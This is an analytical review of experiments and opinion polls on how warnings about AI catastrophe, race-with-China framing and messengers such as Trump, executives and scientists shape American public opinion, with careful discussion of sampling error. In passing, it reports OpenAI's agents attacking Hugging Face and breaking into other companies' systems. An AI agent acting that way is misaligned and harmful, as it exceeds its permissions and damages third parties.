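American politicians often describe AI as a race with China, as though that settles arguments about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that year that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that such talk limits what governments are willing to regulate. Its evidence is about politicians' arguments, which may or may not persuade voters.

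The most relevant randomised test dates from 2018, as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, every participant first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some then read a short news article. In one version, a National Security Council official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another cited Elon Musk as warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third described the same danger and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

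Participants then said whether they wanted more investment in military AI, even if it made the race worse, and whether they wanted cooperation with China, even if America gave up some of its advantages. The official's article and Hawking's had little effect on the answers, but Musk's reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

This is weak evidence about the race frame. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment couldn't measure how the idea affects someone who hasn't been thinking about it. The official may have failed to persuade anyone because participants had already read his argument in the introduction. Each article also had a different speaker, so Musk's name could have mattered as much as the risk of war. Nobody asked participants about regulating AI or slowing it down.

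Polls since then seem to conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that most Americans think it crucial for the US to lead in AI. But when voters had to choose in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (April 2026), most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, although they were less keen than Democrats.

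People can hold both opinions, because few have been asked to choose between them. In GovAI's survey, support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Neither pollster randomly varied whether the question mentioned China, so the polls don't measure the effect of mentioning it. A pollster could measure that effect cheaply by asking everyone about a slowdown and adding a sentence about China for a random half.

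### How long the effects last, and who would have read the message

Hoes and Gilardi, the Georgia State team, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares all asked their questions soon after people received the message, and none reports asking again weeks later. As Zaller's model implies, answers given that soon may reflect only what is fresh in people's minds.

Studies on other subjects have found that such effects fade at different speeds. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised when television advertisements ran and found strong effects that mostly disappeared within about a week. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that much of the effect remained a month later. The effect of an essay like Amodei's might also last among readers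 who finish it, but the effect of five headlines would probably fade quickly, like that of the advertisements.

Experiments also guarantee that people receive the message. If one adult in ten saw similar headlines in ordinary life, with the same effect as in Zurich's first study, the average opinion would move by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale (0.28 × 0.1). This assumes the one in ten are typical. People who click on a story about extinction may already be worried, and those who skip it might be the easiest or the hardest to persuade. Many newspaper readers also rush through articles, but Georgia State removed participants who did so.

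Experiments can also understate the effect of news coverage. A participant sees a message once, whereas news stories about AI danger recur for months, and friends talk about them. Most participants had probably heard the idea before. Hoes and Gilardi began about eight months after the one-sentence statement reached the front pages, so they measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already had a chance to hear the warning.

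## Experiments on who says it: party leaders, scientists and executives

The same warning may persuade some people and annoy others depending on who they think said it. To measure this messenger effect, researchers show everyone identical words, tell each randomly chosen group that a different person said them, and compare the groups' opinions. If the wording also differs between groups, as it did in GovAI's 2018 test of articles about an AI arms race, researchers can't isolate the effect of the messenger.

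Participants also have to believe that each speaker could have said the words. The open letters make this unusually easy, because a researcher could truthfully credit the same text to different signatories. Hinton and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

If about half of participants agree with a statement, such a study would need about 3,100 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two speakers. It would need about 12,500 people to have the same chance of detecting that this difference is five points larger among Republicans than among Democrats.

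### The few tests on AI

Few experiments on AI, even those from 2025 and 2026, vary the speaker in this way. Mitts and Raviv did so for messages about bias, jobs and language models. None of the experiments described here attributes the same extinction warning to different named people.

The clearest published result comes from an experiment on AI and electricity with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). Some participants read that AI could sharply cut energy use in buildings, others read that its power demand could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. Each text had two nearly identical versions, one crediting a scientist or scientific study and the other crediting a news article.

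On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With 14 outcomes and two texts, there were 28 comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected by chance (28 × 0.05 = 1.4).

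This is good evidence that the source hardly mattered to what people believed about the environment. The evidence on regulation is less clear. The scientist's negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 7.6 points, and the news version raised it by roughly 3.3, judging from the combined effect of 5.4. With about 430 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real difference of that size. The two sources were also very similar, since the news articles reported scientists' research and neither version named anyone.

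In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. The labels changed who people thought had written the message, but not how much it persuaded them.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that comes closer to testing whether warnings work better from scientists or from companies. Each of 635 adults spent 40 seconds reading a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Zhang then measured how credible people found the post and how much they feared AI. The experiment also varied whether the risk was visible, which left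 about 53 people in each of 12 conditions, so only large differences between sources would stand out. The data set includes the design but not the results.

The only evidence here about the executives' own warnings comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes sessions in July and August in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script used the fact that Musk, Altman and Amodei worried about catastrophe as a reason for others to worry too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead used the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to both groups. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack.

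An incident may persuade people better than a famous name, but Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script too, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The groups were also small. The result still suggests that conservatives were discounting executives' warnings before Trump called the danger a hoax in September.

### Five quotations without their speakers

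In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 people drawn from a national sample and from six states, five of them Republican. Voters saw statements by five well-known people without the speakers' names. The national figures were as follows.

| Speaker, hidden from voters | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
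|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI-driven scientific progress will bring enormous gains | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Spreading AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32% |

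Altman's statement drew 18% disagreement, Sacks's 21% and Andreessen's 31%, so Andreessen's had almost as many opponents as supporters.

The pope's statement came first, but voters didn't know who had made it, so the table ranks the statements and not the speakers. Some statements are also easier to agree with than others. Few people oppose moral discernment, whereas agreeing with Andreessen means accepting that AI may be the best thing civilisation has made. None of the five statements mentions extinction. The institute could have measured how much each name raised or lowered agreement by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

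The survey did include a randomised test, but it was about candidates. Each respondent heard about a Democrat or a Republican running for Congress who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI (known as preemption), or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

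Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, among both his own voters and Democrats. In the states where he had done worst, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

This experiment measures how taking a position on AI affects a politician's support. It doesn't test whether politicians change public opinion about AI. It is still relevant to legitimacy, because a candidate who can criticise AI companies without losing votes has less reason to stay quiet. But Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote.

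The institute isn't neutral on preemption, which it had campaigned against and already polled on three times. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and that some respondents accused them of favouring AI. But they overstate their results in their summary when they write that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", since they had just found that Republicans in Democratic states rewarded one such position.

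### A politician with no party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to study why AI had not yet divided voters as immigration and trade have. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the American election of November 2024. Randomly chosen groups read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy, and a control group read no statement.

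In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could also choose a petition to support. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one had no clear effect. Only about 3% of the sample signed, although 43% had said they would.

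Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces both its power to mobilise people and polarisation, which would explain why parties had mostly left AI alone. The first claim is too broad, since pessimism didn't reduce mobilisation. The second depends on an unusual measure, which counts polarisation as falling when a larger share of petition supporters choose the balanced petition over the optimistic or pessimistic ones. Two parties could move far apart without that share changing much.

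Most importantly for messenger effects, the politician was imaginary and the same for everyone. Participants had no existing loyalty to or dislike of the politician, which may be why the statements polarised them so little. The effects also faded. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again, and the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

### What people say when they reject a warning

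If people rejected warnings because they distrusted the people giving them, some might say so when asked for their reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups thought people would always control AI (9%), mentioned its benefits (9%) or called the fear science fiction (3%).

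None of the categories is about the signers. The people in this sample mostly objected to the claim itself, and often to the comparison with nuclear war, whereas many critics in the press had complained mainly about the executives' motives. Some who rejected that comparison still wanted AI monitored.

The finding doesn't rule out a messenger effect. Respondents were reacting to the statement, so they had little reason to discuss who had signed it, and those who hadn't followed the news might not have known. People also have limited insight into why they believe things, as Rethink Priorities acknowledge. Someone may dismiss a danger because of who is worried about it, yet sincerely believe their reason is that climate change is more urgent.

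### Party leaders on other issues

Experiments on other subjects show how much a leader's name can sway opinion. In a 2019 study, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about policies such as the minimum wage. They told some participants that Trump supported the liberal position, told others that he supported the conservative one, and did not mention him to the rest. Both claims were true because Trump had taken each position at some point. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position he was said to support. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics followed him most, and so did self-described conservatives, even when he took the liberal side.

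In a more recent randomised experiment by POLITICO and the pollster Public First, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. His opponents would give up about $33 a month to resist such a bill. An endorsement can therefore reduce support for a proposal as well as increase it.

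Arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested persuasive messages against leaders' positions in a 2023 study with 24 policy issues, 48 messages and about 4,500 partisans. Some participants read a message, some learned where their own party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) stood, and some got both, with the leader opposing the message. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but the message moved them about as much when the leader opposed it as when they read it alone.

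That result conflicts with Zaller's resistance axiom, under which a cue makes people less likely to accept the argument. Suppose a Republican's worry about AI is 5 out of 10, a good argument adds 0.5 and Trump's opposition subtracts 1. If Tappin and his colleagues are right, hearing both lowers the person's worry to 4.5. If resistance cancels the argument's effect, it falls to 4. Worry falls in both cases, but in the first the argument is still worth making because it offsets half the drop.

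Researchers disagree about how people respond when the other party's leader takes a position. Anthony Fowler and William Howell found that people moved towards the positions of both parties' leaders, and Hertz (2021) repeated the experiment and got the same result. On climate change, however, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in 2021 that American news outlets had carried far more climate messages from Democrats than from Republican sceptics, and that many Republican voters turned sceptical in reaction to the Democrats. Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman showed people the same climate policies with backing from different parties, and both Democrats and Republicans preferred a policy when their own party backed it.

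These findings can be reconciled if people treat a rival's view as useful information until they tie the subject to a party, and move away from that view afterwards. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would mean that Republicans were still open to Democrats' warnings about AI in 2023 and less open after the autumn of 2026.

Experiments also make cues unusually easy to notice. A participant reads one line about where Trump stands and answers a question seconds later, while a newspaper reader finds the same fact among the many other details of an article. *Real News, Weak Party Cues* summarises a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte, who used cues from real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their policy views.

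Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which party supporters were much less inclined to follow their party after learning that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. AI companies or their executives have funded political groups on both sides of the AI debate, so either side could lose support this way.

### Scientists, agreement and the cost of an endorsement

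Climate campaigners have often told the public that about 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and his colleagues called belief in this agreement a "gateway", because correcting people's estimates of it also slightly changed their views on the climate. In 2024 a large team reported testing such messages in 27 countries. The messages corrected people's estimates and slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not increase support for public action.

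AI researchers have no consensus on extinction comparable to the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. An accurate message about extinction would have to report that researchers are divided, and AI Impacts' test of arguments suggests that their estimates might reassure people. Messages about scientific agreement on AI may persuade people when scientists do agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that consensus messages raised support for beneficial uses of AI, though neither experiment concerned fear of catastrophe.

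The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. People might therefore see a warning from a scientist who built the technology as a sign of prudence, or as an admission that confirms their low opinion of the field.

Scientists can lose trust by taking sides in an election. The journal *Nature* endorsed Biden in October 2020. The following year, the economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Reading about the endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, and they asked for substantially fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines when offered them. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust barely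 rose, and Zhang found little sign that anyone had changed their mind about either candidate.

The endorsement drove readers away from the journal on a subject where it had real expertise, and it barely helped its candidate. This doesn't show that scientists lose trust by warning about AI, because *Nature* told people how to vote, while Hinton, Bengio and the other signers of the May 2023 statement named no party and asked for the danger from AI to be made a priority. The closer parallel would be a well-known AI scientist endorsing a candidate because of that candidate's AI policy. Judging by *Nature*'s experience, the other candidate's voters would then trust the scientist less on AI too.

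### What carries over to AI

Barber and Pope's result is the strongest reason to expect Trump's words to matter, because most voters know little about AI catastrophe, and the participants who knew little followed him most. But participants heard only one of his positions at a time. Republicans who follow the news have heard conflicting positions from their leaders, so they can't simply follow the party. In the autumn of 2026, Trump called AI catastrophe a hoax and later sounded milder, while Mike Johnson asked for guardrails. The year before, Hawley and Sacks, both Republicans, had said nearly opposite things.

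The Institute for Family Studies' candidate test supports this caution. Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the survey came out the next month. His voters in the most Republican states were still less likely to support candidates who favored preempting those laws. Perhaps they hadn't heard that this was his position, or perhaps they cared more about children's safety and their state's right to make its own laws.

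*How new issues become polarized* finds early support from both parties for AI policy in American legislatures, and attributes it partly to the lack of established partisan cues. That support may not last. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects already matched party preferences. Such matches don't prove that party leaders shaped people's views. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds that Democrats in the United States and Green supporters in Germany were more in favor of moderating AI than others were, and attributes this to the influence of party leaders. But people who like regulation could equally be choosing parties that share that view.

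Trump also accused the people making the argument of conspiracy, whereas the leaders in Tappin and his colleagues' experiment only disagreed with an argument. An experiment on chatbots suggests that the difference matters. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people discussed factual misconceptions with a language model. Telling them that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting their beliefs, although it had instructions to remain truthful. If an attack on a human speaker works the same way, an argument that would have moved a Republican's worry by 0.5 points would move it by only 0.36, before subtracting any effect of Trump's disagreement. An attack might reduce Geoffrey Hinton's persuasiveness less than a chatbot's, though, because people may defend a person they already admire.

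The effect of executives' warnings is the hardest to predict, because people can like a company and still ignore its chief executive's fears. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024, while Anthropic's gap was 1 point. The conservatives whom Engagious recruited two months later weren't convinced by the argument that rested on Altman, Musk and Amodei, although OpenAI's reputation suggested that Altman would be a good messenger for them. They may have liked OpenAI for building the technology quickly, in which case a warning from its chief executive would contradict their reason for liking it.

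## What opinion polls show before and after the warnings

In September 2026 the public heard famous people warn about AI and other famous people dismiss the warnings, in real life rather than in an experiment. Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread on 8 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th, and Donald Trump published his "hoax" posts on the 14th. Heads of government argued about AI at the United Nations the following week. If such statements change opinion, polls taken before and after them should differ.

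Other events in the same months could also explain a change in opinion. The best evidence is a question that one pollster asked in the same words before and after the statements. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys capture a single moment.

### Opinion before 2026

The older polls show where opinion started. In a GovAI survey of 2,000 Americans, taken in 2018 and published in January 2019, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. GovAI also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person, and 12% expected an extremely bad result, possibly human extinction.

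In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans which danger was most likely to cause human extinction, and 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war or climate change. That April YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about many dangers but name only one as the likeliest. YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

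YouGov has repeated its question several times. The later figures here come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and from MarketingProfs, a marketing site.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The April 2023 poll came after the pause letter but before the one-sentence statement on extinction. By November the statement had been front-page news, Geoffrey Hinton had spent months giving interviews and Rishi Sunak had hosted a summit on AI safety, but concern was 3 points lower than in April. Sampling error could produce a difference of about 2 points, so the fall may have been tiny. If the statement had raised concern, though, the effect had disappeared within six months. YouGov found that concern fell further in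 2024 and rose again after March 2025.

Democrats and Republicans were still about equally likely to be concerned about AI at the end of this period. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

Some of the most alarming figures also predate the events of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for people to control. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have expected AI to be both too advanced to control and never smarter than people (63 + 61 − 100 =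 24). It seems more likely that many people answer "somewhat likely" to any statement about the future that doesn't sound absurd than that they hold this combination of views. The two beliefs are compatible, though, since a computer virus can get out of control without being intelligent.

### Five polls in a month

Five pollsters asked Americans about AI between mid-September and mid-October 2026. The research firm Public First ran the first poll, for the news site Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports its American results, and Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian site, covers all six countries it polled. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed within days. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives that poll's dates and sample.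 Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) carries the Associated Press's report on the poll it ran with the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the last poll, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | American sample | Subject of the question | Result |
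|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | AI models harming people on their own | Most are worried |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" |
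| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Public First was still interviewing when Trump published his posts, so its results mostly reflect opinion in the first days after Amodei's essay. The last of the five polls ended on 13 October, before Trump's milder remarks in Shenzhen and before Alexandr Wang's essay.

Americans' answers were broadly similar to those in other countries. Public First questioned 12,407 people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of humanity's destruction, and 22% to 33% saw a very small risk or none. Americans were more likely to give the most extreme answer, with 17% thinking destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

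Public First also asked people to choose between pausing the development of more powerful AI and continuing it for the benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain. The United States fell in the middle of this narrow range, at 47.7%, although people in Germany or Spain have no loyalty to Trump and rarely hear from American party leaders. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, relaying the Russian news agency TASS, seems to have mistaken these figures for the share of people in each country who fear AI.

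More people accept a slowdown than a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Public First's question offered only two options, so people in the middle had to pick a side or say they didn't know, as 22% of Americans did.

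### Why the answers range from 33% to 73%

In polls taken within a month of each other, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Differences in wording explain these results much better than changes in opinion, since concern would have had to rise by 10 points in under two weeks and then drop by 40 points in the next two.

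The polls differ mostly because their totals include different numbers of answers. Public First's 63% combines its top three answers and Quinnipiac's 73% combines its top two, while the ABC figure includes only people who chose "high risk". Counting only the strongest answers brings the polls close together.

| Poll | Broad total | Strong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 63% | 37% (almost certain or significant risk) |
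| Quinnipiac | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | not comparable | 33% (high risk) |

The range shrinks from 40 points to 5. Roughly a third of Americans seem to strongly fear AI catastrophe, and another quarter to a third will express a weaker fear if the question prompts them to.

Other details of the wording probably explain some of the remaining difference. Being "concerned" about a possibility can mean thinking it likely, or thinking it so terrible that even a small chance is worrying. Quinnipiac's question, whether future AI "could potentially threaten" survival, is also easy to agree with, because something can threaten survival without ending it. Public First's scale had no option between "moderate" and "very small" for people who consider the risk low but not negligible. Ipsos asked about extinction along with hacking, job losses and inequality, and extinction may have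 seemed remote by comparison.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, like the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey, could honestly tell Public First that the risk is moderate, tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, and decline to tell Ipsos that the risk is high. The same opinion would count towards the 63% and the 73% but not the 33%.

Even polls that use the word "likely" get very different results. In the Yahoo survey of October 2025, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that when the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters seven months later, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Registered voters differ from adults in general, but probably not by enough to halve the figure.

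Broader questions don't always produce higher figures. YouGov once asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race. That term covers AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, yet 41% were concerned, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI alone in April 2023. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, or people may find a named danger easier to imagine than a general category.

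These differences make it easy to produce a false trend by comparing different polls. Comparing *The Argument*'s 27% in June with Public First's 63% in September could suggest that the warnings had more than doubled belief in catastrophe, while comparing Yahoo's 53% with ABC's 33% could suggest that Trump had persuaded many Americans otherwise.

### Questions asked in the same words

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), also gives the results from April 2025.

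| Date | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Between March and September, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Amodei asked for a slowdown and Trump called the danger a hoax, but the share of respondents expecting more harm fell by 2 points. Whether that fall is meaningful depends on how small a change the polls could detect.

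A poll's margin of error is the distance from the true figure within which about 95% of such samples would fall. Quinnipiac's margin was 3.3 points in March, when it interviewed 1,397 people, and 3.5 points in September, when it interviewed 1,202. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3.3² + 3.5²) = √23.14 ≈ 4.8 points

An observed change smaller than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. Even a true change of 5 points would look smaller than that about half the time, and so would often go undetected. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a true change has to be about 1.43 times this margin, or nearly 7 points.

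The observed fall of 2 points is therefore consistent with anything from a real fall of about 7 points to a real rise of about 3. Quinnipiac's polls can't rule out a small effect of the September warnings. But they make it unlikely that the warnings and the break-ins together turned a large share of the public against AI, unless something else was making opinion more favorable at the same time.

The question is seriously limited because it is about daily life. Someone might come to fear extinction and still find AI useful for recipes and emails. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test, but its March release has no comparable result.

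The large change came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Much of the rise came from people forming an opinion, since the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4. Executives' warnings during that year, including Amodei's May 2025 forecast about office jobs, may have contributed, but the statements of September 2026 came too late to have done so.

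Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar rise on a different question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%. In YouGov's polling, concern that AI could end the human race also reached a high in 2023 and then declined. Warnings and impressive new models were both prominent in both periods, so neither series can be used to separate their effects.

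The most careful comparison from before the warnings is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports interviews with the same 1,241 people in February to March and June to July 2026. Asking the same people twice removes chance differences between samples. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change that could still be due to chance. Interviews ended on 19 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, so they provide an unusually good baseline. If Annenberg interviews the same people again, it will be able to show whose minds changed after the warnings.

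### The party gap

By October, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans about extinction. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of it. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. These gaps are what one would expect if Trump's posts had given Republicans a reason to reject the concern.

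However, a gap had opened before he wrote them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares a 2023 poll with a more recent one. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, so almost the entire gap came from liberals becoming more worried.

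Liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump and his advisers had tied themselves so closely to the AI industry. People sometimes move away from whatever a disliked leader supports, and Merkley and Stecula argued that Republicans did this on climate change. Trump could also have affected conservatives without lowering their figure, by keeping them from becoming as worried as liberals did. YouGov's two figures aren't enough to test either idea.

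Polls by Annenberg and Ipsos allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after Trump's posts. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Ipsos asked whether the federal government was doing enough. The figures are the shares of respondents who said it was doing too little.

| Poll | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February to March 2026 | 65% | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
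| Annenberg, June to July 2026 | 68% | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | about 67% | 80% | 54% | 26 points |

The gap barely changed. Republican support for more regulation was 4 points lower in October than in the summer, but Annenberg interviewed only about 500 Republicans, so sampling error could explain the drop. More than half of Republicans still wanted more regulation a month after the president told his followers that the alarm about AI was a hoax.

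The best sign in these polls that Trump's words had an effect is a weak one, and it comes from the answers about extinction. In the mid-September Politico poll, 43% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 34% of people who had voted for Trump answered "almost certain" or "significant", the closest match for ABC's "high risk". That is a gap of 9 points. By mid-October the ABC poll had Democrats at 40% and Republicans at 24%, a gap of 16. Republicans may have become more sceptical in the month when Trump's attacks were in the news. But the questions differed, and Trump voters are not exactly the same group as Republicans. With about 700 people in each group, sampling error alone could also change the gap by 7 points.

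Public disapproval of how Trump is handling AI may limit his influence. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved in both the AP-NORC and ABC polls. Among Republicans who identify with MAGA, 80% approved, but other Republicans were evenly divided. Some of this disapproval is probably about Trump generally rather than AI, since the ABC pollsters had recently recorded his lowest overall approval rating.

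Trump's voters also disagree about what to do. In the Politico poll, 44% of them wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI and 40% wanted to continue. When Public First mentioned other countries, nearly half of them said that the United States should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. Some may well have supported both a pause and staying ahead, depending on the question.

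In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, 26% trusted Democrats more and 19% trusted Republicans more. In April the parties had been roughly even. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on the spring survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarisation "particularly striking" when almost every other issue divided the parties. He thought the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

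### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. These leaders had issued many of that month's warnings, yet 73% of the same sample were concerned about AI threatening human survival. At least 47% were therefore both concerned and distrustful (73 + 74 − 100).

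Nearly half the country shares the worry that executives profess but doesn't trust the executives. Trust in executives therefore can't be what made the worry acceptable to these people, which weakens the idea that executives make a concern respectable by voicing it.

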